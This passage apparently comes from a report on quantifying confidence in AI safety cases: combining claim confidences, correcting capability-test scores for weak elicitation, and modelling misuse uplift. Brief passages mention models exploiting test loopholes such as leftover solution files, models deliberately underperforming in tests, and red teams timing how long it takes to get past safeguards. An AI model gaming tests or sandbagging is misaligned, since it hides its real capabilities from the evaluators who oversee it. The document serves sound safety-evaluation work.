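This reversal also depends on measuring the gain in percentage points. Halving the doubt in either argument halves the total doubt, whether the developer raises confidence in the strong one from 0.9 to 0.95 or in the weak one from 0.5 to 0.75. If the developer has already gathered the easy evidence for the strong argument, work on the weak one could still reduce the total doubt more for the same effort.

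In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call this calculation the product of doubts. They illustrate it with software that a team has both tested and analysed without running it. They want both the argument from testing and the argument from analysis to be sound before anyone accepts the conclusion, but they measure confidence by how many concerns the two arguments remove together.

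The choice of rule can matter more than the confidences. The next table uses Bloomfield and Rushby's example of three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Rule | When it is exact | Combined confidence | Where one more point helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All must hold, and no two can be false together | 0.55 | Every claim equally |
| Product | All must hold, and they are independent | 0.61 | The weakest claim |
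| Weakest premise | All must hold, and the others are true whenever the weakest is | 0.80 | Only the weakest claim |
| Strongest argument | Any one is enough, but the weaker ones add nothing | 0.90 | Only the strongest argument |
| Product of doubts | Any one is enough, and they are independent | 0.997 | The strongest argument |

Bloomfield and Rushby also use a weighted average for claims that cover separate parts of the risk. If 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from a second and 10% from everything else, confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% average to 90.5%. This average is better read as the share of the risk the argument has dealt with than as the probability that nothing will go wrong. For example, a released model faces both amateurs and professional criminals in the same year, and it is safe only if the claims about both hold.

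### When alternative arguments share a flaw

Multiplying the doubts about two arguments overstates confidence if the same mistake could defeat both. Suppose the developer's two arguments both assume that its testers know the techniques real attackers will use. If there is an 8% chance that this assumption is false, and both arguments fail if it is, confidence in the conclusion cannot exceed 92%.

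Suppose the overall confidence in each argument stays at 0.9 and 0.5, and the arguments are otherwise independent. If the shared assumption is true, they succeed with probabilities of 0.9/0.92 = 0.978 and 0.5/0.92 = 0.543, and at least one succeeds with probability 0.990. Multiplying by 0.92, the probability that the assumption is true, gives 0.91. The second argument therefore adds only one percentage point to the first, whereas an independent one would add five. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would raise the total to 0.95. The shared assumption must hold, and it is now the main limit on confidence, as the weakest claim was before.

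Bloomfield and Rushby point out that shared flaws can affect combined confidence more when the separate arguments are weak. Two arguments that each give 49% confidence combine to give 74% when their doubts are multiplied, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they remove the same concerns, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones.

The software example's allowance for shared flaws can be too severe. Testing gives 95% confidence and analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5%. Multiplying this by 90%, the stated confidence that the two methods are sufficiently different, gives 89.5%, which is less than testing achieves alone. If the methods overlapped completely, the test evidence would still support 95%, so a better estimate is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

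### Why a more thorough argument can score lower

Under either the product rule or the sum of doubts, adding any uncertain claim lowers overall confidence. If Barrett and colleagues had noticed an eighth condition and given it 0.95, their result would have fallen from 0.174 to 0.165. A developer could therefore get a high score by leaving conditions out.

One reply is that the shorter argument's score was too high, because anyone who relied on it was treating the missing condition as certain. This is convincing when the extra claim states an assumption that the shorter argument already depended on. It is less convincing when the developer splits a claim into smaller steps and gives each a cautious figure, because the caution accumulates. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to reward smaller, better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments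 are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

Scores can also be too low because the conclusion may be true even if one of the claims is false. If detection took two days, revision three and shutdown one, the first claim in the fragment would be false, but the developer would still meet the seven-day limit. In the running example, multiplying the probabilities of the two claims gives 77%, but calculating directly from the spreads of q and E gives a 93% probability that attackers succeed at most 24% of the time. The direct figure is higher because it includes cases where a very low measured rate makes up for a high elicitation factor.

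Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to put the probability inside the claim when the aim is to quantify something about the system. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing "no unacceptable cyber risk" with a claim that the probability of harm above some amount is at most a stated percentage. In the running example, the developer's formula gives about a 9% chance of yearly harm above $100m, so the developer could claim that this chance is at most 10%. It would still need to say how confident it is in the formula and the spreads.

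### Dependence between claims

The three stages in the fragment may well depend on one another, since the same budget and staff could support all of them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the claims already allow for it, because each stage starts from the success of the one before. The developer's five days for revision, for example, run from the moment of detection. If each figure is an estimate of how likely a stage is to succeed given that the earlier ones have, multiplying them is correct even if the stages are not independent. This defence works only if the assessors meant the figures that way when they chose them.

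For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which claims depend on which others, with a probability for each combination. In one example, with figures they admit to inventing, faulty software still passes its tests 33% of the time. Much of the problem is the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. When they first require strong evidence that the specification is suitable for testing, the oracle improves and the pass rate for faulty software falls to 13%. An evaluator who doubted the scoring of a capability test could use a network in the same way to find out whether better scoring would be more useful than additional attempts.

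### Doubt that comes from ignorance

A confidence of 0.6 might reflect substantial evidence on both sides, or some evidence in favour and very little other evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, distinguishes these cases by giving each claim two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for the claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between the two is ignorance.

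Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a roll will produce a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are known not to have one. An estimate of the probability from the visible sides alone would be 1/3.

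Lohn applies the theory to expert estimates of AI catastrophe, but it also suits claims in a safety case. Suppose half of each doubt in the seven-part fragment comes from evidence against the claim and half from ignorance. The detection evidence then has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 0.8. If the components are independent, the seven beliefs multiply to 0.17 and the seven plausibilities to 0.45. If all the doubt came from ignorance, the range would be 0.17 to 1, and the developer should first collect more evidence. If all of it came from evidence against the claims, belief and plausibility would both be 0.17, and the developer would need a better way to detect attacks and shut the model down.

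The theory is harder to apply when sources disagree. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32 and their plausibility is 1. If both assign it to there being no catastrophe, the result depends on how the analyst handles the conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflicting part and rescales what is left, which gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming and adds that experts would find belief and plausibility as hard to estimate as probability. The argument for using both numbers is that they show a decision-maker how much of the doubt is ignorance.

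### How far to trust the figures

Many safety engineers distrust all such calculations. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, and according to Barrett and colleagues, 13 of them had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. One alternative is to report how many of the known defeaters reviewers have resolved, such as six out of eight. This requires no probabilities, but a fatal objection counts the same as a trivial one.

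Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, attached little significance to the absolute values of their figures and recommended using them to compare arguments or to decide where more work would help. By 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low figures for large arguments and take little account of how the claims support the conclusion.

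Comparisons are more reliable than absolute values, provided the assessor has correctly identified which claims must all hold and which are alternatives. The seven-part fragment scores 0, 0.17 or 0.6 depending on the rule, but the doubt about detection is the one most worth halving under all three. If the seven components had instead been independent alternatives, a small increase in confidence would have been most useful in one of the two already at 0.9.

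## How large the uncertainty from elicitation is

In the running example, the elicitation factor E has a median of 2 and the widest spread of the four inputs, but both are assumptions. Experiments that test the same model in more than one way give some basis for them. In most of these experiments, better elicitation multiplied the success rate by between 1 and 2. But most of the scores started high, and a similar improvement could multiply a success rate of 2% by much more.

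### Why measured scores are usually too low

A model may fail a test because the testing was poor. The testers may have given unclear instructions, left out a tool or ended the run too early. If the model still has its safety training, refusals also lower the score. Technical faults can lower it without anyone noticing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded form that average scores do not reveal.

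Some errors raise the score instead. Testers who adjust their prompts until the model does well on particular tasks may overfit, getting a score that the model would not reach on new tasks. Models also exploit loopholes, for example by finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment.

Evaluators often use the same scaffolding, computing limits and staff for many tests, so a weakness in their methods affects all the results. Suppose a developer tests five dangerous capabilities and, for each, allows for attackers who succeed six times as often as the testers. With the running example's distribution for E, each allowance has a 17% chance of being too small. All five would be too small about once in 7,000 cases if the errors were independent, but 17% of the time if the same E applies to all five. When the error is shared, though, a single improvement in method corrects all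 five results.

### Inference compute

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. Testers cap it to control costs, usually by limiting the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the caps for six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those runs it received feedback after each answer on whether that answer was correct.

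| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1m | 10m | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5m | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3m | 10m | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16m | 30m | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10m | 0.3 |

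The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because testers already use large budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1m tokens instead, and reports that a tenfold increase raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference even from a very low starting point.

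McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers in a run. Compared with a single answer, this multiplied success rates by 1.11 on FrontierMath and 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam, with the other benchmarks in between. They counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model couldn't tell which one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. An attacker who tries an exploit finds out whether it worked, so the runs with feedback are a fair model of a cyberattack on an undefended system, though a defended company might notice the failed attempts.

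Token caps matter most in the tests closest to real misuse. McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50m tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10m to 50m. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack described earlier, no model succeeded with a budget below 30m tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10m would have measured a success rate of zero, however many times the model tried.

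AISI explains this by noting that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that a leading model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5m to 50m tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. This sevenfold increase is in task length, so it cannot be used directly as a value of E. But it could change the conclusion of a safety case whose threshold depends on the length of task the model can complete.

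Newer models gain more from a larger token budget. According to AISI, the performance of many models released before November 2025 levelled off early, and extra tokens mostly added cost. A correction based on those models would be too small for current ones.

### Scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted each question three times with each scaffold. On the harder of two levels, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.56 with ReAct, a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and 0.84 with a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress.

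Several details of the experiment make the 28-point gap less certain than it looks. The figure excludes runs that failed because of a fault in the provider's software, and counting those runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The fault affected requests to fetch web pages, so the excluded runs may have involved harder questions than average, and the real gap could lie between the two figures. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor. Opus did about equally well with the two scaffolds whose tools were identical, so the tools may explain much of the difference. This hardly affects an estimate of E, because attackers can change the tools as easily as the loop. Starace, an independent researcher, also ran every model with its extended reasoning switched off, which attackers would have no reason to do.

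No single correction would suit all five models. With all runs counted, the gap on the harder level was 17 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With the faulty runs excluded, Opus had the largest gap of the three Anthropic models on the harder level, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. On the easier level, with all runs counted, the plain loop was Opus's best scaffold.

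Starace compares the 28 points with an earlier gap of roughly 30, based on figures in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, which requires a model to fix problems in real software. With a simple scaffold, three tools and a limit of 50 messages, it scored about 33%. The best public leaderboard entry known to use the same model scored 62.2%. The comparison was not controlled. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the highest-scoring scaffolds often use extra inference compute and prompts written for the particular benchmark, so the 29 points reflect several improvements at once.

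They also forecast that scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, would be 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation in January 2026, a gap of only 11 points. They think the gap was small probably because far less effort had gone into eliciting performance on Cybench. A small gap in published results can therefore mean that few people have tried to improve elicitation.

Already in 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that changes in elicitation made much more difference than changes in model version on some tasks that require a model to act over many steps (cited in Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, *Frontier Lag*).

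### From scores to elicitation factors

E is a ratio, so it depends on the starting score as well as the gain. Raising a score from 56% to 84% is a factor of 1.5, but the same 28-point gain on a score of 2% would give 30%, a factor of 15.

Neither figure reliably predicts what the better scaffold would do for a model that scores 2%. A compromise is to assume that the scaffold multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor at any starting score. This follows from the logistic model, a common description of test results in which the odds depend on the gap between ability and difficulty. For Opus, the odds rose from 1.27 to 5.25, a factor of 4.1. The same factor would raise a score of 2% to 7.8%, which is 3.9 times as high. The next table repeats the calculation for other results, including the buffer-overflow test of GPT-4 Turbo described earlier.

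| Comparison | Scores | Factor observed | Factor at 2%, same change in odds | Factor at 2%, same gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Opus 4.7, faulty runs excluded | 0.56 to 0.84 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 15 |
| GAIA, Opus 4.7, faulty runs counted as wrong | 0.56 to 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.8 | 8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 to 0.62 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, average of six models | 0.30 to 0.42 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 7 |
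| FrontierMath, average of six models | 0.51 to 0.63 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 to 0.71 | 14 | 24 | 34 |

AISI's cyber results give some support to the right-hand column. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2m tokens might reach 30% at 50m, a factor of 6. On the same trend, a model that started at 50% would reach 75%, a factor of only 1.5. But the 5% and 30% are illustrative, not measured, and the trend can't continue below 0% or above 100%. If a model scores 2% because it lacks a skill that nearly all the tasks require, a better scaffold may not raise its score at all.

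All these factors compare a better test with a worse one, while E compares attackers with testers. It helps to write

E = G × S

where G is the factor by which the best available elicitation would raise the measured rate, and S is the fraction of that best rate that attackers reach. If G is 3 and attackers get two thirds of the way, E is 2. The odds column puts G between about 1.6 and 4 for most of the comparisons, so a median of 2 for E is reasonable if the developer's own testing was fairly basic. A developer that had already tried several scaffolds and large budgets should expect a lower G.

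The buffer-overflow result fits the running example's distribution less well. That distribution gives a value of 24 or more a probability of only 1.5%, yet one appeared among just six results. Large gaps are more likely to attract attention than small ones, so the list probably overstates how common they are. Even so, making the spread of E much narrower than 0.5 would be unwise without evidence about the particular model and tasks.

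Multiplying a factor for scaffolds by a factor for inference compute would usually count some of the gain twice. For example, the leaderboard result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may already include extra compute. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how shortfalls in prompting, tools, reasoning and other settings could compound to leave a model with about 12% of its full capability. They caution that this calculation assumes the settings are independent, although improving one can make up for a weakness in another.

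A high score leaves little room for error in this direction. Two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeed almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow cyber tests with only 2.5m tokens. At a measured success rate of 95%, E cannot exceed 1.05, and the main doubt is whether the tasks were hard enough.

### Which results carry over to dangerous tasks

The AISI results are the most relevant to the running example because they come from tests of hacking ability. Ordinary attackers could also afford the extra compute. A run with a limit of 50m tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a hundred attempts would cost around $1,000. S should therefore be close to 1 for gains from inference compute.

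We can't infer much about cyberattacks from the size of the gap on GAIA or Humanity's Last Exam, because those tasks have little in common with hacking, but the results do show that the gap can differ this much between models. SWE-Bench Verified is closer to hacking, because fixing software and exploiting it both involve reading code, running it and correcting mistakes. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming, hacking and mathematics, and less where feedback is slow, noisy or missing. By that reasoning, extra compute should help less with a laboratory procedure whose result takes days to appear than with an exploit that works or fails at once, though none of these studies tested this directly.

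Benchmarks of harmless tasks also don't measure the effect of refusals. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that even a version of a model trained only to be helpful might be averse to dangerous tasks and do them badly. Including some dangerous tasks in that training would probably fix this. A developer that doesn't include them could have a larger G for cyberattacks than GAIA results suggest.

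### Narrowing the estimate

Evaluators can learn about G by running elicitation as an experiment. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks testers to establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, run a pilot study and keep test answers out of the material they use for tuning. It also asks them to report changes that didn't help, because leaving these out can make lucky results look like progress. Suppose testers try 20 scaffolds, all with a true success rate of 2%, for 230 attempts each. The best of the 20 will typically have about 9 successes, or 3.9%, which is nearly twice its true rate.

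Testing the winner again on new tasks removes this illusion. The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into separate groups: a handful for informal exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This makes overfitting less likely but increases sampling error. Of 71 tasks, only 14 to 21 would count toward the final score. For a model that solves half the tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error would rise from 6 percentage points with all 71 tasks to about 12 with 18. The International Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks in a group matters more.

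#### Curves of score against effort

Plotting the success rate against the token budget shows whether the testers stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the cap as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y is the success rate at a given budget. If the trend continued, a budget ten times larger would add g percentage points. They describe growth as weak when g is below 1. For a model that scores 60%, another point is negligible, but for one that scores 2% it would raise the success rate by half. An evaluator with a low score needs a stricter cut-off, and may not have enough successes to apply it. If a model succeeds 5 times in 230 attempts and two of those successes come in the second half of the token budget, g is 2.9. A tenfold budget would then raise the success rate from 2.2% to about 5.1%, a factor of 2.3, but this estimate depends on just two runs.

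AISI is trying to define the smallest budget at which a test becomes informative. It also wants to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, which it lists as an open question. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, suggests measuring the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this cost per success first falls and then rises, because longer runs more often continue after the model has made a fatal mistake. A criminal who wants the cheapest successes would choose a budget near the one that minimizes this cost, while a hostile state might spend far more on a single target.

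Effort also includes the number of attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget across ten shorter runs instead of using it on one long run, the chance of at least one success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. A developer who includes this gain in E must count the ten runs as one attempt in A to avoid counting them twice in the estimate of harm.

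#### Independent teams

Repeating the test with a second team that hasn't seen the first team's methods gives a direct estimate of how much the score depends on the testers. Suppose three teams make 230 attempts each and record 5, 7 and 14 successes. On the log scale, their results have a standard deviation of 0.23, or a factor of 1.7. Sampling error alone would produce about half of that variance, so each team needs enough attempts to distinguish real differences from sampling error (a later section compares the value of attempts and elicitation). Teams that have read the same papers may also miss the same techniques, and their close agreement would then make E seem more certain than it is.

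#### Comparing testers with attackers

To estimate S, the developer has to compare its testers with the people they stand in for. Joshua Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, compares them by labour and skill. In his example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. The contractors can also read any published techniques that later help the terrorists. AISI adds that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A team of excellent prompt writers with no hacking experience might therefore be a poor substitute for a criminal gang.

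The comparison should cover the most skilled attackers as well as typical ones. Suppose 95% of attempts come from people who succeed half as often as the testers, and 5% from people who succeed ten times as often. The average E is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.975, so the measured rate would be almost right. But the skilled 5% would account for just over half of successful attacks. If the developer looked only at typical attackers, it would set E at 0.5 and miss about half the harm.

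### What testing cannot remove

No test can include techniques that nobody has invented yet. Clymer proposes repeating the tests whenever scaffolding or training methods improve, and responding if the model has become dangerous. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. Once people can download the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model even if new tests show it is dangerous. Clymer also doubts that a developer could assemble a team to match the whole machine-learning research community. Falling prices have a similar effect to new techniques, because token budgets that only a rich attacker can afford today may later be cheap.

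A model might also deliberately underperform in tests, and ordinary improvements in elicitation may not reveal it.

These doubts set a floor on the uncertainty in E. Suppose they contribute a spread of 0.3, and everything that better testing could resolve contributes 0.4. The total spread is then 0.5, as in the running example, because 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². Perfect testing would lower it only to 0.3. A developer that plans to release the weights should probably assume a higher floor than one that can repeat its tests every few months.

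### A safety margin or a probability distribution

A developer can allow for the remaining uncertainty in two ways. It can apply a safety margin by multiplying the measured rate by a fixed number and checking that the result is still below the threshold. Or it can assign a probability distribution to E and use that distribution when estimating harm.

The main advantage of a margin is that a developer can write it into a policy before anyone knows the test results. Outsiders can then check that the developer has kept to it, and nobody can quietly adjust the assumptions after a bad score. Using a margin also avoids putting probabilities on something few people have the experience to judge. If the measured rate is a hundred times below the threshold, margins of 5 and 15 lead to the same decision.

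Closer to the threshold, a developer needs a basis for choosing the size of the margin. With a median of 2 and a spread of 0.5, a margin of 3 has a 64% chance of being large enough, a margin of 6 has an 83% chance, and a margin of 13 has a 95% chance. If better testing reduced the spread to 0.3, a margin of 6 would be enough for 95%. A policy with one fixed margin would neither reward this improvement nor penalize careless testing.

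Margins also combine badly, for the same reason as the worst-case ranges described earlier. If the developer set each of the four inputs in the running example to a value that the input had only a 5% chance of exceeding, it would estimate yearly harm at about $2bn. Using the full distributions in the formula instead gives a 5% chance that yearly harm exceeds about $160m, so the estimate from separate margins is more than ten times too high.

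A distribution can also allow for E being below 1, and the developer can update it after each new experiment. But the results depend heavily on rare, high values of E, for which there is the least evidence. Someone who chose a spread of 0.3 instead of 0.5 would halve the margin needed for 95% confidence, and it would be hard to prove them wrong from the published experiments.

A distribution is better for estimating yearly harm, because the other inputs need distributions too. For a release rule, the developer can take a margin from the distribution, publish the assumptions behind it, and fix both before testing begins. The rule should multiply the upper limit for the success rate by the margin, because multiplying an observed rate of zero would still give zero. After 230 attempts with no successes, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1.3%, and a margin of 6 would raise it to 7.8%.

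## Estimates of uplift, attackers and harm

Capability tests don't show how many people would attempt an attack, how long they would persist, how well they would do without the model or how much damage a success would cause. The running example used a spread of 0.3 for the number of attempts A and 0.4 for the harm per success H, and it assumed that attackers would fail without the model, which avoided the need to estimate uplift. To replace these assumptions with real estimates, a developer has to rely on expert judgement, experiments on people and records of past attacks.

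### Uplift measured in time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could turn such judgements into a risk figure. Its hypothetical developer argues that safeguards would slow attackers enough to keep the risk low. The developer cannot make an inability argument, because its AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt is defined as more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how long attackers need. It speeds up their work, but getting past its safeguards takes time.

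| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| a, expected attempts per year | Expert survey |
| D, expected damage per success | Expert survey |
| f(t), how long attackers are willing to work | Expert survey |
| p_none(t), chance of success after time t without the assistant | Expert survey |
| p_pre(t), the same with the assistant and no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q, requests a novice makes per day when there are no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
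| J(r), time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests | Safeguard test |

(The original writes E(r) for the last input, but E already stands for the elicitation factor here.)

In the safeguard test, a red team tries to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each member takes to get one request answered, then two, and so on. It adds the time they would have lost to account bans, which it estimates in a separate test, and fits a smooth curve to the results.

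The yearly risk in any scenario is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over attackers who give up at different times. To find the chance of success with safeguards in place, the developer shifts the curve for the unguarded assistant:

p_post(r/Q + J(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

After r requests, attackers are as likely to succeed as they would have been without safeguards, but they have spent an extra J(r) getting there. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all:

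U = R_post − R_none

In the running example, attackers make 250 attempts a year and cause $1m of damage per success. Half of them give up after 4 weeks and half after 12. Each week of work adds 0.125 percentage points to their chance of success without the assistant, and 0.5 points with an assistant that has no safeguards. Over an average of 8 weeks, this gives chances of 1% and 4%, or yearly harm of $2.5m and $10m. If getting past the safeguards takes as long as the work itself, attackers do only half as much work before giving up. Their average chance is then 2%, the yearly harm is $5m and the uplift is $2.5m.

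An error in a or D changes the uplift by the same proportion, so twice as many attempts would mean twice the uplift. The formula subtracts the chance of success without the assistant, so an error in that chance has a different effect. If the chance were 2%, the uplift would be zero, and if it were 0.5%, the uplift would be $3.75m. The developer therefore needs to know how well attackers would do without AI, which no test of the AI can measure.

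Clymer and colleagues describe their model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They chose it for its simplicity from many possible designs, and only one of its seven inputs comes directly from a test. They list six assumptions, including that the number of attempts per year is fixed, which rules out a more helpful assistant attracting more attackers. They acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false. They think a developer could make all of them err on the side of caution, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms. Still, they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and they use theirs to ask how quickly a developer must react. In one simulation, someone releases a method that defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold. A developer that can respond within one month would be in time, unless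 attackers could cause the harm within days.

### Attack steps and benchmark scores

The method of Murray and colleagues, which earlier sections used for its treatment of uncertainty, allows AI to affect the number of attackers and the damage as well as the chance of success. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that each combine an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per success.
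3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using incident records, case studies and expert review.
4. Match each quantity to a benchmark that tests relevant skills.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It took the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Its indicators were the benchmarks BountyBench (40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them) and Cybench. For each quantity, the experts made an estimate for each of five tasks of increasing difficulty,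 assuming that the task was the hardest the AI could solve. A developer can then use a new model's benchmark results to look up the estimates without consulting the experts again. This works only if the benchmarks represent the skills that matter. Neither tests social engineering, for instance, which several of the scenarios depend on.

Collecting estimates from experts is slow. One scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, has ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to provide 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional profiles in their prompts. One human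 expert then checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated that the best AI systems of October 2025 had already raised the risk. More attackers, more attempts, better chances of success and greater damage all contributed, so a developer that considered only the chance of success would have missed part of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet. The method may understate the risk if a few very large attacks cause most of the damage, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average.

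### How far the experts disagreed

An earlier pilot shows the disagreement in detail because it published every expert's answers. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a single stage of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group tries to create and deploy malware. They told the experts that the group's chance of success without AI was 25%. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had an AI that could solve a particular Cybench task but nothing harder. They worked in two separate groups, where they gave a first estimate, discussed it and then gave a final one.

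| Hardest task the AI can solve | Time taken by the fastest human team | Final estimates, group A | Final estimates, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5½ hours | 70–75% | 38% |

The five final estimates for the hardest task average 58%, but none is between 38% and 70%. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill and would benefit greatly from an AI that could solve such problems. Group B thought that isolated puzzles are weak evidence about malware development, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an AI effectively. Running the benchmark again could not settle this disagreement, because both groups already assumed they knew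 exactly which tasks the AI could solve. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag tasks would not help, and recommend tests that more closely resemble real attacks, such as uplift studies.

How much the five estimates disagree depends on how the risk estimate uses them. If it uses them as chances of success, their spread is about 0.15, smaller than that of any input in the running example. If it uses them as increases over the 25% baseline, they range from 13 to 50 percentage points, and their spread doubles to 0.30. The disagreement would hardly affect an estimate of total harm, but it would affect an estimate of the harm that AI adds.

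Close agreement within a group is weak evidence of accuracy. On the fourth task, one member of group A raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after talking with colleagues who had started at 55% and 60%. If only group B had met, its two estimates of 38% for the last task would have looked like a consensus.

In the December study, the nine experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the other quantities have no upper limit. The experts' stated ranges were also not a reliable guide to their errors. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people who recognised their own uncertainty might. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.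 One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it.

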